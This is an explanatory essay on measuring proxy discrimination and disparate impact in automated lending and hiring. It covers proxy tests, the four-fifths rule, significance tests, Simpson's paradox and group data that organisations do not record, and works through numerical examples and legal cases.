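Whether default depends on group or on neighbourhood, East looks riskier, and a lender using a model with no field for group would charge East's residents more. If default depends on group, neighbourhood predicts default only because it indicates which group a resident is likely to belong to. The 100 members of group A in East would then pay more than members of group A in West, although they are no more likely to default. If default depends on neighbourhood, perhaps because a large employer in East has closed, neighbourhood predicts default equally well within each group.

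The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for variables whose predictive power comes from a link with the protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues illustrate this definition with an insurer that can't use genetic tests and instead considers membership in a support group for Huntington's disease. Membership predicts illness because it indicates the mutation. By contrast, a hiring model might favour applicants with a large vocabulary. If education enlarges people's vocabulary and makes them less religious, the model will disadvantage religious applicants. But vocabulary predicts applicants' qualifications through education, not religion, so Prince and Schwarcz would call this ordinary disparate impact.

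Most real variables probably fall somewhere between these cases. A neighbourhood may indicate ethnicity and also affect how easily people find work.

### Correlation and mutual information

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes between a proxy's capacity (how accurately it can recreate the protected attribute) and its use (whether it affects the model's predictions). A photograph of a face can usually reveal skin colour, but a model that processes photographs doesn't necessarily use that information.

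The simplest measure of capacity is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 where two variables have no linear relationship. In the lending example, the correlation between neighbourhood and group is 0.6. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a variable X and group membership Z, it is

I(X;Z) = Σ p(x,z) log₂ [p(x,z) / (p(x)p(z))],

where the sum covers every combination of values. If neighbourhood and group were unrelated, each of the four combinations would contain a quarter of the borrowers. The actual shares are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives 0.278 bits. Knowing the group outright would be worth 1 bit, because the groups are equally large.

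Mutual information can detect relationships that correlation misses, such as when a group's members cluster in the middle of the income range. But both measures average over the whole population, so a value that few people have barely affects the result, even if it nearly reveals their group membership. Analysts have many measures to choose from, and Tschantz warns that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and label variables as proxies when they are only weakly associated with a group.

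### Recovering the group from the other features

A test that uses all the features at once can find complex proxies as well as simple ones. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, train a classifier to predict each person's group from everything except the protected attribute. If the best classifier does no better than chance, the features contain no usable information about the group.

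Ordinary accuracy is a poor way to score this classifier. If a group makes up 3 per cent of the population, a program that assigns everyone to the majority is right 97 per cent of the time without identifying anyone in the minority. Feldman and colleagues therefore use the balanced error rate, the average of the classifier's error rates in the two groups. This program's error rate is zero in the majority and 100 per cent in the minority, so its balanced error rate is 50 per cent, the same as for coin tosses.

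They then link this rate to the 80 per cent benchmark. Let β be the selection rate of the disadvantaged group. At an impact ratio of exactly 0.8, the other group's selection rate is β/0.8, or 1.25β. Anyone who sees the decisions can use them to guess people's groups, by assigning everyone the rule selects to the advantaged group and everyone it rejects to the disadvantaged group. The guess is wrong for a share β of the disadvantaged group and a share 1 − 1.25β of the other. The balanced error rate is therefore

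(β + 1 − 1.25β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8.

A lower impact ratio makes the guess more accurate. So if the best classifier has a higher error than this, no rule that uses those features and selects at least a fraction β of the disadvantaged group can have an impact ratio of 0.8 or below.

The employment-gap filter passes 70 per cent of women, which puts the threshold at 0.4125. Guessing that everyone who passes is a man and everyone who fails is a woman would be wrong for 70 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men, a balanced error rate of 0.40. This is just below the threshold, as expected for an impact ratio of 0.78.

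Feldman and colleagues tried the test on firefighters' promotion exams, German credit records and census incomes, including versions they had altered to remove information about group membership. No data set that passed the test produced a disparate impact with any of the three kinds of classifier they used.

A pass is less reliable if the classifier is weak, because a weak classifier may miss a pattern that the lender's model finds. The method also works poorly when the rule selects few people. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that a rule can have a balanced error rate arbitrarily close to one half, whatever its impact ratio. For example, a rule that selects 1 per cent of one group and 0.1 per cent of the other has an impact ratio of 0.1, but guessing people's groups from its decisions gives a balanced error rate of 49.6 per cent, barely better than chance.

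Failing the test does not prove discrimination either. As Datta and colleagues note, almost any protected attribute can be predicted from enough input features, so banning data that can predict one would rule out most machine learning.

### Whether the model uses the proxy

Datta and colleagues check whether a model relies on a proxy by examining its code. They break the program into intermediate calculations, such as a single question in a decision tree, and measure two things about each.

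The method measures two properties of each intermediate result in the system's calculation. The first is its association with the protected attribute, scored from 0 to 1 using mutual information. The second is its influence on the decision. To measure influence, the analyst replaces one person's intermediate result with that of another person chosen at random, leaves the rest of the calculation alone and records how often the final decision changes. The method reports a proxy use wherever both numbers exceed limits the analyst has set.

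Examining a system's code can expose discrimination that doesn't appear in its results. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that hides its use of race by offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and probably won't accept. If half the people in every postcode are interested, the bank could make offers to the interested half in white postcodes and the uninterested half in Black ones. Both groups would receive offers at the same rate, but the code would still contain a step that sorts postcodes by race and changes the decision.

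A person still has to decide which uses of these variables are acceptable. Datta and colleagues removed sex from a Japanese credit data set and trained a decision tree, which first split applicants by whether they were jobless. Joblessness was more strongly associated with sex than the tree's final decisions were. Yet they accept that a lender might justify asking about unemployment as a business necessity.

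The method requires the program's code and data on people's group membership. It examines one expression at a time, so it can miss many weak proxies that together have a large effect. The original software covered decision trees, linear models and a few similar model types. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* develops a definition of proxies and algorithms for detecting them, both specific to linear regression.

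"Use" can also be defined more broadly, to include a variable's effects through other variables. Weerts and colleagues imagine a hiring model that gives little weight to degree subject but a lot to years of programming experience. Changing the subject on an application would barely affect the score. But people who study software engineering start programming earlier, so their choice of subject affects their experience and, through it, the score. Some researchers would count that as using the degree subject, though it would not count under the test of Datta and colleagues.

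### Sharma's distributional proxy test

Lenders have to make such judgments about hundreds of variables. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), some lenders keep green, yellow and red lists, and regulators haven't given them a numerical standard. The paper proposes one. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research, has patents pending on some of the methods and has a commercial interest in them.

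The test looks for the most revealing value of a variable instead of an average association. It has five steps.

1. Choose a group and find its share of the population, π.
2. Divide the variable into regions. Each category can be a region, and a numerical variable can be split into, say, ten equal parts.
3. Calculate the group's share of the people in each region and take the largest.
4. Choose B, the strength of evidence that should count as too revealing, and calculate the threshold T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).
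5. Flag the variable if the largest share is at least T.

The Bayes factor B is the share of group members who are in a region divided by the share of everyone else who is. Before the analyst knows anything about a person, the odds that the person belongs to the group are π to 1 − π. Once the analyst learns that the person is in the region, the odds become Bπ to 1 − π. T is these new odds expressed as a probability.

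With B = 19 and a group that makes up half the population, the threshold is 19 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 19 × 0.5) = 0.95. For a group that makes up 3 per cent, it is 0.57 / 1.54, or about 0.37. The right-hand column below gives the strength of evidence needed if the analyst used a threshold of 0.95 for every group.

| Group's share of the population | Threshold with B = 19 | B needed to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
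| 80% | 0.99 | 4.75 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 76 |
| 3% | 0.37 | about 614 |

A single threshold would therefore make it very hard to find proxies for small minorities. Shares measured in small regions are also noisy, so the largest of many will tend to be too high. Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval and adjusting the threshold when the lender has had to infer people's groups.

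Sharma first tried the test on artificial data with 10,000 records and a group that made up 20 per cent of the population. The table shows the average results for three variables, each with a true Bayes factor of 19 in its most revealing region.

| Where the group is concentrated | Largest group share | Mutual information | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly towards one end of the range | 0.81 | 0.204 | 0.57 |
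| In one tenth of people, near the middle | 0.78 | 0.098 | 0.02 |
| In a rare value that 1% of people have | 0.74 | 0.009 | 0.16 |

The largest share is similar for all three variables, but mutual information differs by a factor of more than 20, and correlation is almost zero for the second variable. All three shares are slightly below the threshold of 0.83, so the test would tend to miss variables of this strength. When the true Bayes factor is 40, the averages are above the threshold.

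On the census data that Datta and colleagues used, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male, and "wife" and work as a private household servant as proxies for being female. It also flagged several countries of birth as proxies for race. It flagged birth in the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the category "other", although only 20 per cent of people born there belonged to it, because the category covers less than 1 per cent of the whole data set.

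The employment-gap filter would pass this test at B = 19. Women are 40 per cent of all applicants and 67 per cent of those with a gap, which is well below the threshold of 93 per cent. A gap is three times as common among women as among men, which is enough to breach the 80 per cent benchmark but far too little to identify anyone's sex. Sharma designed the test to find variables that might amount to disparate treatment, so a lender that used only this test would miss many disparate impacts.

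### Adjusting a proxy instead of removing it

Removing a flagged variable also removes whatever it contributes to the prediction. Sharma's alternative is a feature adjuster, a second model that uses a person's other features to calculate a correction to the flagged variable. The adjuster is trained to reduce the largest group share as far as it can while keeping the corrections small. It needs data on people's groups only during training.

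In the artificial data, adjustment brought every flagged variable below the threshold. When a variable was a strong predictor, adjusting it kept 68 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that removing it would have lost.

Sharma also tested the adjuster on census data from California, where a low level of education was a proxy for belonging to "some other race". Adjustment cut the largest group share from 0.29 to about 0.16 and kept roughly three-quarters of the variable's contribution to predicting income. But Sharma set B at 3 for this experiment. At B = 19, the threshold would have been about 0.72, and the test wouldn't have flagged education.

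Neither the test nor the adjuster handles complex proxies. Town and side of the river would both pass the test, since each town and each side of the river is half minority. Sharma acknowledges this limit and leaves complex proxies to the separate methods for finding and reducing disparate impact.

### The Earnest settlement

A student lender's use of schools' loan default rates shows how the law can treat a plausible predictor that differs by race. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General announced an agreement with Earnest Operations, which refinances student loans (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest's scoring model for refinancing included the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate of loan defaults associated with a particular college or university, which the US Department of Education publishes.

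Earnest's staff chose the model's variables and weights because they expected them to predict default. A higher score brought better loan terms. According to the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the model used the default rate until 13 September 2017, and Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be penalised. The Attorney General alleged that this was unlawful discrimination under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the state's consumer protection law, and that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact.

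Earnest denied breaking the law, and no court ruled on the allegations. It agreed to pay $2.5 million, to stop using the default rate or rank of an applicant's school in any model, and to test its underwriting models for fair lending every year. The settlement also covered other practices, including a rule that automatically rejected applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card.

A school's default rate could predict repayment for different reasons. Graduates of a school with a high rate may have learned less or earn less, which would make the rate informative about borrowers of any race. Or the rate may be high because many students come from families with little wealth to fall back on, which is more common among Black and Hispanic families. An applicant with good income and savings would then lose points because other students' families have little wealth.

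An analyst could distinguish these explanations by comparing borrowers of the same race, with similar incomes and credit records, who had attended different schools. If those from schools with high default rates defaulted no more often than the others, the variable would add nothing legitimate to the score. The settlement contains no such comparison and does not report the size of the racial gap. It is evidence that a regulator will challenge such a variable, but not that the variable lacked independent predictive value.

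### Whether independent predictive value excuses a proxy

Suppose the comparison had shown that the school's default rate did predict repayment among borrowers of the same race. Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, that part of its predictive power would not be proxy discrimination. Sharma quotes a stricter definition from the Federal Reserve, under which a variable is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group. The case for a narrow definition is that almost every useful variable differs somewhat between groups. If all of them counted as proxies, the term would no longer distinguish models that reconstruct a forbidden trait from other models.

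Sharma objects that such definitions depend on what the model predicts, so the same postcode could be a proxy in one model and not in another. The word "solely" also makes the Federal Reserve's definition too narrow. Suppose the default rate were 13 per cent in East and 7 per cent in West, but within each group the two areas differed by only half a percentage point. Nearly all of the postcode's predictive power would come from group membership, but it would still not count as a proxy.

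Tschantz concludes that no single definition is correct and that the term covers several related concerns. A variable's capacity, its use and its effect on outcomes are all matters of degree, and the term fits better when more of them are present. Giving the model the protected attribute and checking whether it stops using the suspected proxy would not always settle a case. Tschantz points out that some learning algorithms use every variable that correlates with the outcome, so they would keep the proxy even if it added no predictive power beyond the attribute.

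Another approach is to examine a system's decisions instead of asking which variables are proxies. In *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, a 2026 essay in the Stanford Law Review Online, Swisher argues that asking whether a variable is "really" a proxy often leads to disputes that nobody can settle. Swisher proposes that the law presume discrimination whenever the mutual information between a system's decisions and a protected attribute exceeds a ceiling, perhaps 0.1 bits. The essay's example is a hiring model that recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. Its recommendations carry 0.278 bits of information about race, which is above the ceiling, so the law would presume discrimination without requiring a plaintiff to identify the variable responsible.

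Swisher concedes that any such ceiling is somewhat arbitrary, but so is the 80 per cent benchmark. According to Swisher, Fagan prefers a comparative rule that would require a decision-maker to choose the available tool with the least total "proxy power".

The ceiling does not account for independent predictive value at the first stage. If the lender in the earlier example refused all loans in East, its decisions would carry 0.278 bits of information about group membership even if default depended only on neighbourhood. Swisher answers that the presumption is rebuttable, so the lender could still defend its model by showing that it has a compelling interest and that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

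More seriously, the ceiling can miss disparities that existing law already covers. The employment-gap filter's impact ratio is below 80 per cent, but its decisions carry only about 0.05 bits of information about sex, half of Swisher's illustrative limit. This is possible because mutual information measures how well decisions identify a group, and a rule can exclude many more women than men without reliably identifying either sex.

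The definition of a proxy matters more in some legal systems than in others. Weerts and colleagues argue that under European law, a model may discriminate directly if it disadvantages people through a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute, as pregnancy is to sex. The organisation then has almost no opportunity to justify the criterion, however well it predicts. American law generally treats the use of a neutral variable as disparate treatment only if someone chose it to disadvantage a group. In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff doesn't have to show that the variable is a proxy, and the employer or lender can use its independent predictive value as part of a business necessity defence.

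## Measuring the gap between groups

A claim of disparate impact starts with a count of the people a rule accepted and rejected in each group. Analysts can calculate several measures from those counts, and one measure may show a gap that matters when another does not.

### Ratios, differences and average scores

The employment-gap filter passes 70 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men, so its impact ratio is 0.78. The difference in selection rates, the higher rate minus the lower, is 20 percentage points.

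The difference shows how many people a gap affects. If the filter had passed women at the men's rate, 80 more of the 400 women would have got through. A rule that selects 2 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women has a worse ratio, 0.5, but among 400 women the gap affects only four. The ratio is more useful for scarce jobs, where the difference will be small even if women have half the men's chance.

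Many systems produce a score and leave the cut-off to the customer. For scores, analysts use the standardised mean difference,

d = (average score of group A − average score of group B) / s,

where s is the typical spread (the pooled standard deviation) of scores within the groups. If the averages are 700 and 650 and the standard deviation is 100, d is 0.5.

The standardised mean difference, d, needs no cut-off, but it can miss a gap at the top of the range. Suppose scores in two groups are normally distributed with a mean of 700 and standard deviations of 100 and 80. Then d is zero, but a cut-off of 900 selects 2.3 per cent of the first group and 0.6 per cent of the second, an impact ratio of 0.27.

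### The four-fifths rule

The 80 per cent benchmark dates from August 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice published *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the rule, as printed in EEOC (2024), the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must produce evidence that it is valid, or justify it in some other way.

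The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines give an example in which an employer hires 60 per cent of white applicants, 51 per cent of Black applicants, 48 per cent of Hispanic applicants and 45 per cent of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios relative to white applicants are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the four-fifths rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians.

The agencies called this a rule of thumb, "not intended as a legal definition", for directing their attention to serious discrepancies. They denied that it tolerates 20 per cent discrimination. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a special recruiting programme has brought in an unusual pool of candidates.

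EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how to assess adverse impact when the selection tool is software. Chien and colleagues quote the commission's warning that the four-fifths rule is "merely a rule of thumb". The commission voted on 8 December 2026 to rescind the rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, but liability for disparate impact under Title VII remains.

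### Testing whether chance could explain a gap

Even a rule unrelated to sex will rarely pass exactly the same share of women and men, because the shares depend on who happens to apply. This is true even if the software would reject the same people every time. A significance test shows how often a gap as large as the observed one would arise if group membership made no difference.

The usual test for two selection rates is the two-proportion z-test. It has three steps.

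1. Find p, the selection rate for both groups together.
2. Calculate the standard error, √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)], where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups.
3. Divide the difference in selection rates by the standard error to get z.

If group membership made no difference, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5 per cent of the time. Analysts conventionally call a result outside that range statistically significant. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

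Suppose an employer selects 200 of 400 men and 35 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.35, a difference of 0.15. The combined rate is 235 out of 500, or 0.47, which gives a standard error of 0.056 for the difference. The difference is therefore 2.7 standard errors. The table compares this employer with a much smaller one and with a large online platform. It includes a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data.

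| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 200 of 400 (50%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.70 | 0.53 to 0.93 | 2.7 | 0.007 |
| Small | 20 of 40 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.70 | 0.36 to 1.37 | 1.1 | 0.27 |
| Platform | 25,000 of 50,000 (50%) | 24,000 of 50,000 (48%) | 0.96 | 0.95 to 0.97 | 6.3 | below one in a billion |

The medium employer fails both tests. The small employer has the same ratio, but its gap could easily be due to chance. The platform comfortably meets the four-fifths benchmark, although its gap is almost certainly not due to chance.

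The two tests disagree because the impact ratio measures the size of the gap, while z also depends on the number of applicants. If the selection rates stay the same and the number of applicants in each group quadruples, z doubles and the ratio doesn't change. Almost any difference is significant with enough applicants, but even a large one may not be when there are few. If the small employer's true selection rates were 50 and 35 per cent, the test would give a significant result only about one time in five. The agencies gave this weakness as their reason for relying mainly on the four-fifths rule.

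The small employer's p-value therefore doesn't show that the employer treats the sexes equally. Its confidence interval runs from a severe disadvantage for women to a considerable advantage for them, so the size and direction of any gap remain uncertain. The platform's interval shows that its gap is real but small.

### Fisher's exact test

The z-test relies on an approximation that becomes unreliable when the counts are small. A common rule of thumb is to calculate how many people the employer would select and reject in each group if both groups had the same selection rate, and to use Fisher's exact test if any of those four numbers is below five.

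Fisher's test holds the totals fixed and counts every possible set of selections. In an example from the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, an employer selects 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, an impact ratio of 0.67. There are 27,405 ways to choose four people from the 30 applicants. Of these, 4,845 include no women and 11,400 include exactly one, so a random draw would include at most one woman 59 per cent of the time. Without further information, the agencies would not ask this employer for evidence of validity.

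The agencies also use a simpler check for small samples, which is to see whether changing one decision would change the result. If an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black selection rate would have been higher than the white rate.

The exact test and the approximation sometimes lead to different conclusions. If an employer selects 9 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the z-test gives a p-value of 0.019 and Fisher's test gives 0.057, on either side of the conventional 0.05 limit. Fisher's test is the better choice here, but the limit gives too much weight to such a small difference in method. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) reports that courts have accepted both kinds of test and must choose between them on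 the facts of the case.

### Comparing selections or rejections

The employment-gap filter passes women at 0.78 times the men's rate and rejects them at three times the men's rate. When a rule rejects few people, the gap can look small if pass rates are compared and large if rejection rates are compared. The agencies illustrated this with a ban on applicants with arrest records that would disqualify 10 per cent of Hispanic people and 4 per cent of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90 and 96 per cent, a ratio of 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified and the national sample is large.

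The same problem arose in a lawsuit over hair drug tests that the Boston Police Department ran between 1999 and 2006. Over 99 per cent of white people and over 98 per cent of Black people passed, according to Quimbee's *Jones v. City of Boston*. Seven of the ten Black plaintiffs were officers the department had fired after they tested positive for cocaine. In 2012 the trial judge ruled against the plaintiffs because the pass rates easily met the four-fifths rule. Califano and Kappelman (2012) report that the judge rejected the plaintiffs' significance tests on failure rates, reasoning that the rule concerns selection.

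That objection makes sense for a ratio but not for a significance test, because the difference in rates and the size of z are the same whether the analyst counts passes or failures.

The court of appeals found in 2014 that the plaintiffs had shown a disparate impact. According to Courthouse News, the court illustrated the benchmark's flaw with a hypothetical Boston force of 500 Black and 1,200 white officers. The city could dismiss 90 Black officers and no white officers and still meet the benchmark, because 82 per cent of the Black officers would remain. The difference in retention rates between the two groups would have a z-score of about 15.

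The court also refused to require plaintiffs to prove that a gap is large enough to matter in practice. Maatman and Riley (2014) explain that the court saw a safeguard in the fact that plaintiffs generally need large samples to show that a small gap is statistically significant. But this gives little protection to anyone who runs a large automated system, since a gap between selection rates of 50 and 48 per cent is significant with about 4,800 applicants in each group. Stenger (2015), in *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston*, argued for a practical-significance requirement, and Chien and colleagues report that courts generally look for both practical and statistical significance.

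### Who counts as an applicant

An analyst can change a selection rate by changing its denominator, the number of applicants. Under the Guidelines, an applicant is anyone who has shown an interest in being considered, and people who withdraw no longer count.

Suppose the employer with the gap filter says in its advertisement that it rejects people with recent gaps. As a result, 100 of the 120 women and 50 of the 60 men who would have failed decide not to apply. The filter now passes 280 of 300 women and 540 of 550 men, and the impact ratio rises from 0.78 to 0.95. The rule still excludes the same people, but most of them no longer appear in the data. This is why the Guidelines make an exception for employers who discourage applicants.

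Analysts can instead compare the people selected with those who might have applied, but they then have to choose the area and qualifications that define this group. Watkins and colleagues give the example of comparing firefighters who serve Brooklyn with the population of either Brooklyn or all of New York City. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population.

If one person applies online for 30 posts and the same software rejects all 30 applications for the same reason, counting them as 30 separate decisions makes the sample look larger than it is and inflates z. Counting each person once avoids this, but it hides that one rule excluded that person from 30 posts.

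### Which groups to compare

The four-fifths rule compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, which may not be the largest group. In the following invented example, white applicants are the majority.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Ratio to white applicants | Ratio to the highest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 200 (50%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Asian | 100 | 60 (60%) | 1.20 | 1.00 |
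| Black | 100 | 42 (42%) | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Black applicants are above the benchmark if the majority is used as the standard, but well below it under the Guidelines. Combining Asian and Black applicants into a single "non-white" group would hide the gap completely, because the software selects 51 per cent of the combined group.

Using the group with the highest selection rate as the standard can let a very small group distort the comparison. If the software selects four of a group's five members, that group's rate of 80 per cent could put every other group below the benchmark. The Guidelines limit this problem by not requiring a calculation for groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the labour force or workforce.

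### Pooling and Simpson's paradox

Combining data from several jobs or periods gives a larger sample. If the small employer in the earlier table got the same results ten times, it would have selected 200 of 400 men and 70 of 200 women, and z would rise from 1.1 to about 3.5. When a sample is too small to be reliable, the Guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. A vendor whose customers all run the same model may therefore be able to detect a gap that no single customer could.

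Pooling results across jobs can create a gap between groups or hide one. If a company uses one screening program for two jobs, and women apply mostly for the job that is harder to get, the pooled results can show women passing at a lower rate than men even when the rates are equal within each job.

| | Women selected | Men selected |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 (80%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
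| Office | 80 of 400 (20%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |
| Both jobs | 160 of 500 (32%) | 318 of 500 (64%) |

Women do slightly better than men in each job, yet the overall impact ratio is 0.50. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because 80 per cent of the women applied for the office job, where most applicants of either sex fail. With other numbers, women could do worse in every job and still have the higher rate overall.

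To combine the jobs without this distortion, an analyst can calculate how many women would have been selected for each job if sex made no difference, then add the results. The warehouse had 500 applicants, a fifth of them women, and 380 were selected, so the expected number of women is 76. For the office it is 78.4. The total of 154.4 is slightly below the 160 women actually selected, and the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which formalises this comparison, gives a z of about 1.1. There is no sign that the program disadvantages women within either job.

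The right comparison depends on how people came to apply for each job. If they chose freely from a list, the two jobs involve separate decisions. If the company's software recommended office jobs to women and warehouse jobs to men, analyzing the jobs separately would hide the effect an analyst should be looking for, and the overall figures would be more informative.

### Where the threshold is set

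The impact ratio depends on the cut-off, as the earlier example of two overlapping bell curves showed. A vendor that doesn't know where its customers will set the cut-off has to choose one for its audit, and the resulting ratio can be misleading. In that example, a cut-off of 675, midway between the two averages, gives a ratio of 0.67. If the two groups are the same size, an employer that interviews only the top 5 per cent would need a cut-off of about 845, where the ratio is 0.35. Reporting the ratio across the range of cut-offs that customers use would avoid the problem.

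Some programs rank applicants without a cut-off, and recruiters read down the list until they have enough candidates. The analyst can then compare the share of each group that appears among the first 10, 50 or 100 names, depending on how far recruiters usually read.

### Intersecting groups

A rule can treat women and Black applicants almost as well as everyone else and still exclude many Black women. In this example, the company has 100 applicants of each kind.

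| | Men selected | Women selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Black | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Total | 110 of 200 (55%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | |

The impact ratio is 0.91 both for women compared with men and for Black applicants compared with white applicants. But the company selects Black women at two-thirds the rate of white women or Black men.

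The agencies did not require employers to compare such subgroups. They reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup, though the apparent exclusion of a subgroup might suggest discrimination. Their assumption may be fair for a height requirement or a single written test, but it is less safe for a decision tree, which can apply different questions to different people and so have an adverse impact on a subgroup without having one by race or sex alone.

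Subgroups quickly become small when characteristics are combined. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, two age bands and two disability categories make 40 combinations. With 1,000 applicants, each combination would have an average of 25 people, too few to detect any but the largest gaps.

### Correcting for many comparisons

An analyst who makes many comparisons will find some gaps by chance. If a company runs 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level and none of its rules is related to group membership, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

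The impact ratio has the same problem, because it compares the highest and lowest rates, which are chosen after the results are known. Suppose five groups of 50 applicants each have a true selection rate of 50 per cent. The lowest observed rate will typically be about 42 per cent and the highest about 58 per cent, a ratio of 0.72. An employer that treats all five groups identically would therefore usually fail the four-fifths test for at least one of them.

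The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent limit by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.0025, which requires a z of about 3.0. The gap between Black and white women in the example above has a z of 2.8 and a p-value of 0.005. It would still be significant after a correction for the six possible pairs of subgroups, where the limit is 0.0083, but not after a correction for 20 tests.

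Bonferroni's method makes false alarms rare but makes real gaps easier to miss. An auditor choosing which rules to examine further may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it flags. The auditor can also use one period's data to find suspicious gaps and the next period's data to test them.

The parties can dispute how many tests to count when correcting for multiple comparisons. An employer could divide its workforce into so many categories that any correction would make a real disparity hard to detect, while a plaintiff could search dozens of comparisons and report only the worst. Someone who names one rule and one group before seeing the figures has made one comparison and has no reason to correct for others.

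### Reducing the legal test to one number

Watkins and colleagues argue that computer scientists have mistaken one part of disparate impact law for the whole. They trace the error to the definition that Feldman and colleagues used, under which a data set "has disparate impact" if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes is at most 0.8 times the majority's. The definition turns a regulator's rule of thumb for employment into a general test, and compares the minority with the majority instead of the group with the highest rate. It also leaves out the choice of population, the significance test and the employer's chance to justify the practice.

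Watkins and colleagues examined seven software packages for measuring fairness and found that six suggested an 80 per cent threshold. One, Aequitas, also applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, including error rates, which the Guidelines' rule does not cover. Another, Audit-AI, called the ratio "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". The four packages with public download figures together had at least 600,000 downloads, although more than half were for Fairlearn, the one package without a threshold.

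*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) still calls the four-fifths rule the "dominant legal test for adverse impact" in the United States and describes falling short of it as failing to reach "legal parity".

A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, as Watkins and colleagues say, but they go too far in calling the figure irrelevant. The trial judge in the Boston case relied on it, and the Supreme Court's majority cited it in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about firefighters' promotion exams, as an article on Mondaq notes.

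There is also a good case for using the impact ratio as a first check. Any employer can calculate it without a statistician and track it from month to month. It can reveal a large gap at a small firm that a significance test would probably miss, and it doesn't flag every trivial gap at a large firm. New York City's audit law requires employers that use automated hiring tools to report it. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring their results whatever happens to the federal rule, because a problem costs much more to fix after someone sues.

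The four-fifths threshold does most harm when developers treat it as a target. A company could adjust its software until it selects 50 per cent of men and exactly 40 per cent of women, then report that it complies. With 10,000 applicants of each sex, the software would select 1,000 fewer women than men, a difference with a z-score of about 14. If the company published the number of applicants and selections in each group for each job, alongside the ratio, anyone could calculate the other measures and see how much the result depends on which one is used.

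## Measuring the gap when group membership is not recorded

Every measure described so far needs a separate count for each group. Many organisations can't produce these counts because they have never asked people about their race, religion or health. They can infer group membership from names and addresses, invite people to disclose it voluntarily, or get help from somebody who already holds records of it. Each method introduces errors, some of which can be larger than the gap being measured.

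### Why the data is missing

American law doesn't let most lenders require applicants to state their race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that credit card and car loan companies are under this restriction even though they must show that they don't discriminate by race. They may only invite applicants to state it, on the understanding that the answer is for checking compliance and won't affect the decision. Mortgages are the main exception. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to report applicants' race, so much of the research on lending uses mortgage data. Large employers have usually held data on race and sex because they had to report it to the federal government, which has moved to end that requirement.

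In Europe the obstacle is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which treats ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as a person's explicit consent. Age and sex are not special categories, so a European employer could fairly easily check the employment-gap filter for a difference between women and men, but not for one between ethnic groups. The restriction exists because a file of everyone's ethnicity also makes it easier to discriminate.

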